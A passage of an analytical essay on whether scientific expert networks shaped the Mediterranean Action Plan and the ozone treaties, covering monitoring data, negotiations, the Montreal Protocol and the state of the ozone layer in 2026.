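National laboratories have measured pollutants for the Med Plan since 1975, under a programme called MED POL. Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, tried to use these measurements to find out whether pollution had fallen. They analysed the data statistically, read the plan's policy documents and interviewed scientists. The study began as a chapter of Sofia Frantzi's doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2007), which describes about six months of work at the secretariat in Athens and 25 interviews there.

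The public database for 1975 to 1993 holds about 10,000 samples of marine life tested for mercury, lead and other trace elements, from 812 stations, and about 4,000 tested for chlorinated compounds such as DDT, from 456 stations. Detecting a trend requires repeated measurements of one substance in one tissue of one species at one place. Species and tissues absorb pollutants differently, and larger fish tend to contain more mercury. However, about nine in ten stations had fewer than 25 observations each, counting every substance, species and year together.

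The best mercury record came from Haifa, where a laboratory took 98 measurements from one species of bream in six of the years between 1985 and 1991. Levels stayed roughly stable. For PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, the best record was 16 measurements of red mullet from a Spanish station over three years. Frantzi and Lovett concluded that these data could not show how the sea as a whole had changed. Their finding therefore leaves open whether the plan cleaned the sea.

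Governments did little to fill the gaps. Only eleven countries signed monitoring agreements with MED POL between 1999 and 2004, and only Croatia, Cyprus, Tunisia and Turkey supplied figures for what towns and factories discharged from 2001 to 2003. Several others ran monitoring programmes at home but did not want an obligation they might later be unable to fund. EU members already had to report similar data to the EU in a different format and saw little reason to do the work twice.

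### Whether science still steered the plan

Governments went ahead with the land-based sources protocol without this information. In 1997 they adopted a programme whose targets included halving releases of mercury, cadmium and lead by 2005 and ending them as far as possible by 2025. Every country then compiled an inventory of its emissions for 2003, as a baseline for later cuts, and wrote a national action plan. Few countries had enough measurements, so the inventories relied mostly on emission factors, which are standard estimates of how much each kind of plant releases.

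The plan also had no permanent scientific advisory board, unlike the equivalent conventions for the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic. It had no routine for using monitoring results in decisions. One interviewee told Frantzi that "the gap between scientifically correct and politically acceptable is huge".

Frantzi and Lovett concluded that Haas's theory probably explains how the Med Plan was formed but cannot explain how it was operating by the mid-2000s. This nearly reverses Haas's emphasis, since he thought scientists mattered more to what governments did after the first agreements than to the agreements themselves. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Haas looked for scientists in government posts, while Frantzi and Lovett looked for decisions that used monitoring data. A biologist in an Egyptian ministry could shape policy for years without citing a MED POL sample,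 and interviews in Athens would reveal little about her. The study is good evidence of a weak link between regional monitoring and regional decisions, but weaker evidence that experts had lost influence inside national governments.

Other parts of the thesis raise more doubt about institutionalisation. Only three environment ministers attended the plan's main meeting in 2005, and countries' day-to-day representatives were rarely senior officials. MED POL continued to train people, but nobody checked whether they stayed in relevant jobs. Scientists may have kept the posts that Haas thought so important while those posts became less influential.

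### A working institution and a clean sea

Kütting argues in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that scholars had judged the Med Plan by the wrong standard. *Institutional effectiveness* is how well an agreement functions as an organisation and whether it changes what its members do. *Environmental effectiveness* is whether it prevents or removes environmental damage. An institution can hold regular meetings, adopt protocols and keep hostile governments talking while the sea gets no cleaner, and Kütting thinks the plan came close to this.

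Part of Kütting's case concerns oil, the main worry of the plan's designers in the 1970s. The first two protocols covered dumping and emergencies, but not the oil that tankers routinely released while loading and unloading. A global shipping convention, MARPOL, restricted those discharges, but some Mediterranean states had not joined it. The land-based sources protocol set no emission limits at first. Governments then spent nearly ten years negotiating a protocol on offshore drilling, with the oil industry heavily involved. In her view, they produced no clear standards.

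She also argues that MED POL's research rarely reached policymakers. Drawing on Haas's own book about the Mediterranean, she reports that governments had agreed on thirteen early research projects by 1976 but scientists completed only two. France blocked money for studies that might have weakened its position in the talks on land-based pollution. If so, a government with a stake in the outcome limited what the experts could find out, well before ministers had to decide whether to listen to them.

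Kütting infers the lack of environmental benefit mainly from the texts of the protocols and from unused research, not from measurements of the water. A town could have built a sewage works because of the plan even though no protocol set a limit. Her standard is also very demanding, and she calls it idealistic. Her criticism of the promises is harder to answer, because a government can hardly break a promise that sets no limit or deadline.

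People who worked with the plan were split in much the same way. Frantzi asked 25 of them to rank statements about it, then statistically grouped those with similar rankings. Those who saw cooperation between hostile states as a success in itself were mainly the plan's staff and the campaign groups registered as its partners, although the staff were divided. The independent researchers and most of the outside consultants cared more about whether governments carried out the law and whether the sea improved, and they thought the plan rather ineffective.

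### The sea without the plan

Defenders of the plan can reply that the sea might have become much dirtier without it. Haas reasoned this way when he set the condition of the sea against the region's rapid industrial growth. Political scientists have tried to make such comparisons precise with a measure called the Oslo-Potsdam solution. It can be written as

effectiveness = (*N* − *A*) / (*N* − *O*)

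where *N* is the pollution that would have occurred without the agreement, *A* is actual pollution and *O* is the level that would be best for all the countries together. A score of 0 means that the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means that it achieved everything it could.

In an invented example, 100 tonnes of a metal reach the sea each year and the best level would be 40. If 160 tonnes would have reached it without the agreement, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. If the figure would have been 110, the score is 10/70, or about 0.14. The sea is equally polluted in both cases, and the scores differ only because of a number that nobody can observe. Frantzi, in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*, reports an objection by Oran Young, a scholar of environmental regimes, that the estimates of both *N* and *O* in such calculations leave out important factors.

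In the Mediterranean, even *A* is uncertain. An estimate of *N* would also have to account for European law, cleaner technology, foreign loans and whatever controls governments would have adopted on their own. The reply may well be right, but there is little evidence for it, and one could use much the same reasoning to excuse almost any agreement in a growing economy.

Selin and VanDeveer (2002), in *Hazardous Substances and the Helsinki and Barcelona Conventions*, compared the Mediterranean with the Baltic, where states on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention in 1974. They found that the Baltic had clearly improved over two decades, although levels of some hazardous substances remained high. The Mediterranean was generally believed to have achieved much less, but they warned that its data were unreliable.

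The Baltic regime differed in ways that could explain this. Its members had agreed on about 200 detailed recommendations, and Finland and Sweden had paid to keep it running in its early years. Selin and VanDeveer also describe the Baltic convention as a response to growing public and scientific concern. That fits the idea that an attentive public helps, but the two seas differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

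### The European Union as paymaster and enforcer

Since the 1990s the European Union has made the environment a priority in its relations with its Mediterranean neighbours and has gradually taken over much of the role that UNEP played in the 1970s. By 2005 the plan's ordinary budget was about €7 million a year. France, Italy, Spain, Greece and the European Commission paid more than three-quarters of it, and UNEP gave less than €20,000.

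The Union can also fine its members, which the Barcelona Convention cannot do. Frantzi found that the Union's members applied the convention more strictly than other states, mainly because its requirements often matched European rules. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled in two cases about the Étang de Berre, a polluted lagoon near Marseille, one of them brought by a fishermen's association against the electricity company EDF. As Frantzi reads the rulings, the convention binds the Union's Mediterranean members as European law because the Union has ratified it.

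The European Union's involvement makes Haas's theory harder to test for later decades. A beach in Spain may be cleaner because of a European directive rather than the scientists' network. Marine scientists may have influenced the directive too, but a researcher would have to show that separately. According to Frantzi, the Union also had its own reasons to take part, including trade, migration and stability on its borders. In Sebenius's terms, the believers had gained a powerful ally that shared only some of their aims.

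### The official record from 2023 to 2026

The plan's first full report on the quality of the sea came out in 2017, more than forty years after the plan began. UNEP/MAP, the plan's secretariat, says the report was based on existing data. The second report, UNEP's *Mediterranean Quality Status Report 2023* (2023), assesses whether the sea has reached "good environmental status". Governments endorsed the thresholds for judging this in December 2023, and acknowledged in their decision, published by UNEP, that the values would change as reliable data became available.

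The headline figures now concern problems the founders hardly considered. IISD's *Summary report, 2–5 December 2025* (2025), an account of the members' meeting in Cairo, says that more than 200,000 tons of plastic waste enter the sea each year and that the water is warming 20 per cent faster than the global average. Neither figure measures whether the mercury and sewage that worried scientists in 1975 have declined. About 9 per cent of the sea is legally protected, but IUCN, the international conservation union, reported in January 2026 that only a small fraction of the protected areas had effective management, adequate enforcement or long-term funding.

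Compliance is easier to judge, and it is poor. In December 2023, according to UNEP, eight of the 22 parties had still not submitted their national reports for 2018–2019. Two years later in Cairo, the head of the compliance committee again described low rates of reporting, and governments agreed to let countries combine several overdue reports into one. The committee can examine individual cases, as it did with Spain's Mar Menor lagoon, but the members responded to its findings by thanking Spain for the steps it had taken and encouraging it to reach full compliance.

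Money is short as well. IISD puts total funding for 2026–2027 at €37.6 million, down 17 per cent from the previous two years, and governments refused to raise their contributions. The offshore protocol took effect only in 2011, seventeen years after its adoption, and Israel complained in Cairo that the plan still lacked the staff to implement it. The oil and gas producers' association favoured in-kind support for training. Its help may be useful, but it would leave the regulators partly dependent on the firms they are meant to regulate.

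Science seems to have a firmer place in the plan than Frantzi and Lovett found. When delegates and campaigners in Cairo proposed changes to the monitoring policy, the secretariat answered that the convention's scientific bodies had worked on the text and would have to review any changes. Governments also endorsed the summary of a report on climate change, water, energy and food by MedECC, a network of Mediterranean climate experts. Endorsing a summary requires no spending, so how much governments spend on its recommendations will be better evidence of the experts' influence.

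### What low public attention may have cost

Frantzi's interviewees said few people had heard of the Med Plan. Greeks were mostly unaware that their country hosted its secretariat, and even some officials in the responsible departments did not know of the regime. This obscurity plausibly made the plan easier to neglect, though no study discussed here tests that directly. The convention has no fines, so embarrassment is one of the few penalties available, and a government is unlikely to be embarrassed by failing to submit a report that no voter or journalist expected.

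The plan's obscurity may also have hurt its funding. By April 1994 members owed it $3.7 million, equal to seven months of its budget, and it nearly collapsed. According to Kütting, governments give the plan little money because they consider it unimportant, and it then cannot produce the information that might change their minds. Public concern could break this cycle. But governments had paid more than 98 per cent of their contributions for 2025, so if the plan is still as obscure as Frantzi found it, obscurity does not always lead to arrears.

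The closest evidence on enforcement comes from Israel. Frantzi cites research by Erika Weinthal and Yael Parag, who found that Israel had passed the required laws but kept polluting the main rivers that flow into the sea. They blamed this on the lack of a strong environmental movement. Campaign groups later changed how Israel managed its coast, largely by going to court. This suggests that experts need someone outside government to insist on enforcement, but that a few organisations with good lawyers can do so without broad public interest.

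Poverty, rather than a lack of public concern, could explain much of the weak record. Frantzi cites an estimate that more than 48 per cent of the largest coastal cities had no sewage treatment, and poorer countries could rarely afford advanced plants however much their citizens cared. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare countries with similar wealth but different levels of public concern about the sea. That comparison requires discharge measurements that most governments have not supplied.

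## How atmospheric scientists and officials shaped the ozone treaties

Poor measurements make it hard to tell what the Med Plan achieved. The effects of the ozone treaties are easier to judge, because governments agreed on numerical cuts and scientists have spent decades tracking the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, industrial gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. By then, thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the regions where most people live, so officials had to rely on experts.

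In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argues that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers influenced when and how strictly governments regulated CFCs. His evidence comes from more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and from UNEP and State Department files.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

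Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A thin scattering of it in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. CFCs do not burn, poison people or corrode metal, and this stability made them popular with industry from the 1930s. It also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The simplest of the reactions that follow has two steps:

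Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom converts an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and is then free to react again. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound. Bromine from halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, does similar damage.

Over Antarctica in winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from harmless compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly. Scientists' models in the mid-1980s did not include these reactions.

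CFCs last so long that they go on damaging ozone for decades after emissions stop. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, gave the Senate figures that allow a rough estimate of the delay (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He put the natural level of chlorine over Antarctica at 0.6 parts per billion. Ozone there collapsed after the level passed 2, and by the late 1980s the atmosphere held about 3. People had added some 2.4 parts per billion, which would have to fall to 1.4 for the total to return to 2. If all emissions stopped at once and the added chlorine had an average lifetime of *T* years, this would take *T* × ln(2.4/1.4) years, or about 0.54*T*. The two most common CFCs last roughly 50 and 100 years, which gives a wait of between 27 and 54 years. The real wait is longer because old refrigerators and foam continue to leak.

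A government that waited for proof of damage would have committed itself to decades more of it. This gave the scientists a strong argument for acting early, but they also had to ask ministers to impose immediate costs for benefits that their successors would see.

### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, were studying what NASA's rockets might do to the atmosphere. They worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of no large source of chlorine. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as such a source in a paper in *Nature*.

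*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the help of an environmental group, warned of 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States if ozone fell by a tenth, and called for a ban on CFC spray cans. In Haas's terms, they had a policy enterprise as well as a causal belief more than ten years before any ozone treaty.

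American regulators banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, after a consumer boycott had already pushed most manufacturers to switch. In 1977 Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby public health. That wording later allowed the agency to act on scientists' judgement, without proof that ozone had already been lost.

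The European Community did less. In 1980 it froze its capacity to make the two main CFCs and required a 30 per cent cut in their use in aerosols. Its factories had enough spare capacity to raise output a good deal despite the freeze.

When UNEP brought governments together to discuss a treaty, each side proposed that the others adopt the measures it had already taken. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted controls on aerosols, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no cuts. Governments promised only to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information. The text mentions CFCs only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer.

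By then, the scientific case had been public for eleven years. Expert knowledge had helped change American law but had produced no international limit on CFCs.

### The people in Haas's community

UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists fourteen people, ten of whom worked in the United States.

The university scientists supplied the causal beliefs. Besides Molina, Rowland and Cicerone, they included Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy, atmospheric physicists at Harvard, and Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany. Crutzen had warned in 1970 that nitrogen compounds could deplete ozone. Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey supplied the most startling measurements. At NASA, Stolarski worked on the chemistry, and the British physicist Robert Watson helped organize joint assessments by scientists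 from different countries.

The other members held posts that let them turn these beliefs into policy. Lee Thomas ran the EPA, where officials in the air and international offices prepared proposals for controls. John Negroponte and Benedick, at the State Department's bureau for oceans, environment and science, took those proposals to other governments. Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist, headed UNEP and chaired or steered much of the bargaining. Peter Usher, a meteorologist, ran UNEP's work on the atmosphere.

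A network like this could take an idea from a laboratory to a negotiating table through its own members. But Thomas, Negroponte and Benedick were not atmospheric scientists, and they probably do not meet Haas's own requirement of recognised expertise. They look more like the allies that Sebenius thinks experts need. The difference affects how much the case can prove, because if officials count as members for wanting strong controls, a strong American position shows almost by definition that the community was influential. It is more informative to ask how scientists won such officials over, and the assessment of the mid-1980s is the best evidence of that.

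### A joint assessment and two workshops

In 1984 NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began a review of everything known about the ozone layer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the German research ministry and the European Commission took part. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year, under American leadership, and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages.

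European sponsorship made the review harder for European governments to dismiss as an American document, just as Algerian ministers would have found it hard to dismiss Algerian biologists. Benedick says that governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable needed an accepted body of data before they could reach a political solution. He took part in the effort and had reason to speak well of it, but he also acknowledges how much the science could not yet show. The models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them. At existing levels of emissions, they predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation even showed a decrease.

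The projected health effects depended heavily on how fast CFC emissions would grow. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that these effects were 90 per cent greater in scenarios where emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than in those where they grew by 1.2 per cent. Over fifty years, the first rate multiplies annual emissions by 3.4 and the second by 1.8. Chemists could not say which rate was more likely, because that depended on how many refrigerators and circuit boards people would buy. The EPA had the RAND Corporation study the market for CFCs, and RAND reported in May 1986.

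UNEP sponsored two informal workshops that year to deal with such questions before the formal talks. The first, in Rome in May, covered demand for CFCs and the cost of replacing them, and settled little. At the second, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September, participants compared ways to design controls. Scientists, officials, company staff and campaigners could discuss options there without committing their governments, and several participants later credited the meeting with making the two sides less suspicious of each other.

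The Leesburg workshop deserves only part of the credit. In the same month, the main coalition of American companies that made or used CFCs announced that it would accept international limits, which removed an obstacle that no workshop could have removed.

### The fight inside the Reagan administration

On 3 November 1986, the State Department issued its principles for a treaty. It wanted a freeze on the main CFCs and halons, then cuts that could eventually reach 95 per cent, with regular reviews of the science. Formal negotiations opened the next month.

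Other parts of the administration were slow to notice what the State Department and the EPA had proposed. In the spring of 1987, when the talks were well under way, some officials tried to reverse the US position and have Benedick dismissed. They belittled the science and suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan then personally confirmed that the United States would seek strong controls.

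The experts and their allies benefited from moving first. By the time their opponents organised, the American position was public and other governments had begun to respond to it, so abandoning it would have been embarrassing. This fits the finding that experts do better when they shape the terms of a debate early. But they also needed pressure from Congress, because their posts alone did not protect them. Senator John Chafee had introduced bills to restrict CFCs, and when he asked Benedick at a May 1987 hearing whether these had helped the negotiations, Benedick said yes. Foreign governments could see that if the talks failed, Congress might cut American CFC use anyway and keep out products from countries that did not cut theirs.

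In 1983, President Reagan's White House ignored the head of the EPA over acid rain. Four years later, Reagan sided with the agency on ozone, although it had no more formal power than before. Scientists' broader agreement on ozone may explain some of the difference. The companies' decision to accept controls may also explain some of it, because it left opponents inside the government without their most natural allies.

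### What European governments agreed to

The European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent of cuts, though Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted. Benedick says that the Community's position relied largely on data from Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, and that company executives often sat on official delegations. The American team once came across a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem letterhead. Benedick negotiated against the Community and doesn't claim to be neutral, but the letterhead is fairly strong evidence of company influence.

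In the spring of 1987, UNEP tried to narrow the scientific disagreement by having modellers run the same possible controls through their different models and compare the results. Before that, a government that disliked one forecast could quote another, and nobody could easily tell whether the forecasts differed because of the chemistry or the emissions the modellers had assumed.

Procedure also helped. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' council drew up the Community's positions, and the chair changed every six months. Haas notes that this committee could support stricter controls once Britain was not on it, though Britain could still block a decision in the full group, which worked by consensus. Britain had held the chair in late 1986, so it left the committee in July 1987, two months before the final conference, through a regular rotation that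 the experts did not influence.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, credit Tolba's powers of persuasion with bringing them to sign. The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons and limited each country's consumption, which it defined as

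consumption = production + imports − exports

with a deduction for any amount destroyed. A country that made 100 tonnes, exported 30 and imported 10 would therefore have a consumption of 80, and a 50 per cent cut would bring it down to 40.

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No cuts | No cuts |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20 per cent cut from 1993, 50 per cent cut from 1998 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1992 |
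| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997, phase-out from 2000 | 50 per cent cut from 1995, phase-out from 2000 except for essential uses |

Poorer countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. The protocol also restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a government could have good reason to join even if it doubted the chemistry.

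Scientists had convinced governments that CFCs were dangerous enough to limit, but no model had shown that 50 per cent was the right cut. Governments reached that figure by bargaining, as Sebenius would expect. The Americans had asked for far more, and the European Community had started from little more than a freeze.

### What the negotiators knew about the ozone hole

Farman and two colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole in *Nature* in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. Their balloon and ground measurements at Halley Bay showed that ozone in September and October was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Japanese scientists had published low readings a year earlier without realising what they meant. Benedick says that American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their software rejected values so far below what the models predicted.

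The British paper blamed CFCs for the ozone loss. Andersen and colleagues point out that this went beyond the evidence, which showed that ozone and CFC levels had changed together but not that one had caused the other. Some scientists thought shifting winds might have brought in air with less ozone, and others suspected the solar cycle.

During the talks, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not match the models and might have had natural causes. American negotiators based their case on long-range forecasts for the whole planet, and Benedick says he insisted that his delegation never exaggerate that case. The negotiators all knew about the hole, and it may well have worried them, but nobody could tell them what had caused it.

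While governments were negotiating the Montreal Protocol, an expedition was investigating whether industrial gases were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. In August and September 1987, scientists flew a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane through the stratosphere there to measure its gases. About two weeks after the protocol was signed, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. By October, McElroy was telling the Senate that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible. This evidence came too late to explain why governments signed the protocol, but in time to affect how they revised it.

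### From half to nothing

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a new analysis of the Antarctic results and all the earlier measurements. The panel found that ozone had declined slightly but significantly between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. It also attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs and halons.

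The models behind the protocol had predicted neither the ozone hole nor the losses further north, so they probably underestimated future losses as well. The panel's findings also implied that the 1987 cuts could not repair the ozone layer over Antarctica. If firms release 100 units of a long-lived gas each year and natural processes remove 20, halving emissions to 50 still adds 30 units a year to the air. Even holding chlorine levels steady would have made the Antarctic loss permanent, because they were already well above the level at which the hole had appeared. To lower chlorine levels, governments had to end nearly all emissions.

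Government positions on CFCs changed quickly between 1988 and 1990. Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, called for a total ban in September 1988. The twelve European Community countries agreed in March 1989 to end their use of CFCs. In London in June 1990, 93 countries agreed to phase them out by 2000. They also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that the 1987 Montreal Protocol had left out, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

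The protocol's designers had made such revisions easy. Governments could tighten the limits on a listed gas by a vote that bound every member, without waiting for each parliament to ratify a new treaty. In 1988 Tolba set up panels of experts to advise on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics, and governments could not edit their findings. The Med Plan never had a permanent scientific board of this kind. The ozone panels were institutionalised much as Haas describes, which helps explain why each new finding went straight into the next round of talks. Their influence also depended on having alarming findings to report, and there were many in the first years.

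### Countries where the community was strong and weak

If the community affected policy as Haas claims, countries where its members had access to government should have supported cuts earlier than other countries. The list of members allows a rough test.

| Country | Members in Haas's community | Position before Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ten, in universities, NASA, the EPA and the State Department | Cuts of up to 95 per cent |
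| West Germany | Crutzen | Part of the opposing bloc, but moving towards elimination by 2000 |
| Britain | Farman | Opposed strong controls |
| France | None | Opposed strong controls |
| Japan, Soviet Union | None | Opposed strong controls |
| Canada, Norway, Sweden and several other small or medium-sized states | None | Favoured early action |

Countries with more members of the expert network tended to seek deeper cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States fits this pattern best. It had most of the members, including those in senior posts, and asked for the deepest cuts. France, Japan and the Soviet Union also fit the pattern.

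The British case supports the idea that access matters more than knowledge. The team that discovered the hole was based in Britain, and Watson and Usher were both British but worked for NASA and UNEP. According to Benedick, the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission in 1985 for "obvious political motives", and American chemical manufacturers made up the shortfall. Others might explain the decision differently, but either way Farman's team had no leverage over British policy. A government-sponsored group of British scientists published its first report on ozone in 1987 and its second in 1988, after the Ozone Trends Panel. Margaret Thatcher changed British policy in the autumn of 1988. British scientists therefore had a channel to ministers before Montreal, but the policy changed only when the evidence had become much stronger.

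The last row of the table is a problem for Haas. Benedick lists nine governments besides the American one that were ready to act before the science was certain: Australia, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. None had a member on the chart. The chart probably leaves out less prominent scientists who advised these governments, and the UNEP assessment was available to everyone. But several of these countries made no CFCs, so cuts cost them less, which explains their position without any experts. Cost could also explain much of the rest of the table, since Britain and France had large producers to protect. It does not explain the American position, since the United States had the largest producer, DuPont, and still asked for the largest cuts.

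Haas describes a more indirect influence on Europe than the table shows. He says the expert community's most important achievement was influencing the American government and DuPont, which then changed the situation for other governments and firms. A European minister did not have to believe in the chemistry to see that the Americans might restrict imports or that DuPont might sell a substitute first. The order of events fits this account. Washington committed itself in November 1986, the European Community began to accept cuts in 1987, and its governments came to support a full phase-out only after March 1988.

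The evidence therefore supports Haas's claim better on the timing of the rules than on their strictness. It is hard to see who besides the scientists and their allies in American agencies would have pressed for large cuts in 1986, before anyone had proved the damage. Governments would probably have acted anyway after 1988, once they had measured losses over their own cities, but a few years' delay would have put a lot more long-lived chlorine into the air. The strict rules of 1990 owe more to the new measurements. Members of the community organised much of that research, but by then ministers no longer had to rely on a forecast.

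### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Chlorine levels have responded slowly, as the chemistry implies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000, thirteen years after the Montreal Protocol, and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

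The hole itself is a noisier measure. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. But NOAA (2026) reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. An unusually strong polar vortex had enlarged the region cold enough for rapid ozone loss.

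Scientists at NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland, who long led NASA's ozone research team, said that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere had held as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000. Nobody could make that kind of comparison for the Mediterranean. Newman's comparison also understates the treaties' effect, since without them the chemicals would have kept increasing after 2000.

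The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Newer research suggests that recovery could take longer. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that these emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such leaks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade. The next official assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), published with WMO, UNEP and others, is coming out in stages, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

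## How much public concern and industry mattered to the ozone treaties

In *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis on ozone and climate diplomacy, Rowlands quotes Haas's view that neither public feeling nor campaign groups did much to bring about controls on CFCs, and that they mostly supported rules governments had already made. Yet Americans had begun to give up CFC spray cans more than ten years before the Montreal Protocol. Whether ozone is a case of policy without broad public concern therefore depends largely on the country and the years in question.

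### The American aerosol boycott

American shoppers reacted to Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper faster than regulators did. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) says they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Gill's *Lessons from Montréal*, an article in a student journal, says demand had fallen 66 per cent from its pre-1974 peak by 1977. Both figures come from *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick's book about the negotiations, so they count as one source. Gill also cites some independent support, a New York Times report from June 1975 that some chemical producers had cut their CFC output by 40 per cent for lack of demand. The United States had been in recession for part of that time, so fear of skin cancer probably does not explain the whole fall.

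Sunstein argues that so many people changed their habits because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans required very little sacrifice. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann adds in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that companies already had the technology to supply roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans filled with butane.

Legislators followed in 1977, when Oregon became the first state to ban CFC aerosols, thirteen others considered bills to ban, restrict or study them, and Congress gave the EPA its new power to protect the ozone layer. Sunstein credits the 1978 federal ban on non-essential aerosols with a fall of nearly 95 per cent in American aerosol production. But if that fall and Gill's 66 per cent fall start from the same peak, shoppers had already brought about some 70 per cent of the reduction before the ban, or more than half on Sunstein's lower figure for the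 boycott.

Whether the aerosol boycott caused the ban is less clear. Congress held hearings before the end of 1974, and a task force under President Ford called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that federal agencies begin writing rules. Officials and shoppers were reacting to the same hypothesis at about the same time. The boycott did make the ban cheaper, because the aerosol market had already shrunk considerably by 1978.

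Public action also depended on the experts. Nobody can see the ozone layer, and Rowlands argues that concern about it could not have arisen without prompting from the media or campaigners. By 1977 the subject was familiar enough for Hollywood to release *Day of the Animals*, in which damage to the ozone layer turns mountain wildlife vicious. Scientists had supplied the causal belief, and millions of people had acted on it before most of the evidence was available.

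This concern does not seem to have lasted. The science became less alarming around 1980, the Reagan administration was sceptical of new rules, and Sunstein finds that little happened on CFCs from 1980 to 1982. In 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

### A weaker response in Europe

Sunstein describes the public in most European countries as relatively indifferent to ozone, and Gill reports that aerosol sales fell far less there in the 1970s than in the United States. Gill attributes this to a lack of activism among European scientists and campaigners, and to competition from other worries, including acid rain, chemical spills and the Chernobyl disaster, although Chernobyl happened in 1986 and so cannot explain sales in the 1970s.

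The evidence for European indifference is weaker than the evidence for the American boycott. Sunstein relies on a history by Edward Parson, and Gill relies again on Benedick, who spent years negotiating against the Europeans. Gill also reports that when the European Community decided in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from its 1976 level, use had already fallen by 28 per cent. The rule was close to symbolic, since it required a further cut of only 2 per cent of the 1976 level. Europeans responded less than Americans, but a drop of more than a quarter in four years is not what one would expect if nobody cared. Some of it may have come from shoppers and some from the voluntary codes that European governments preferred to regulation.

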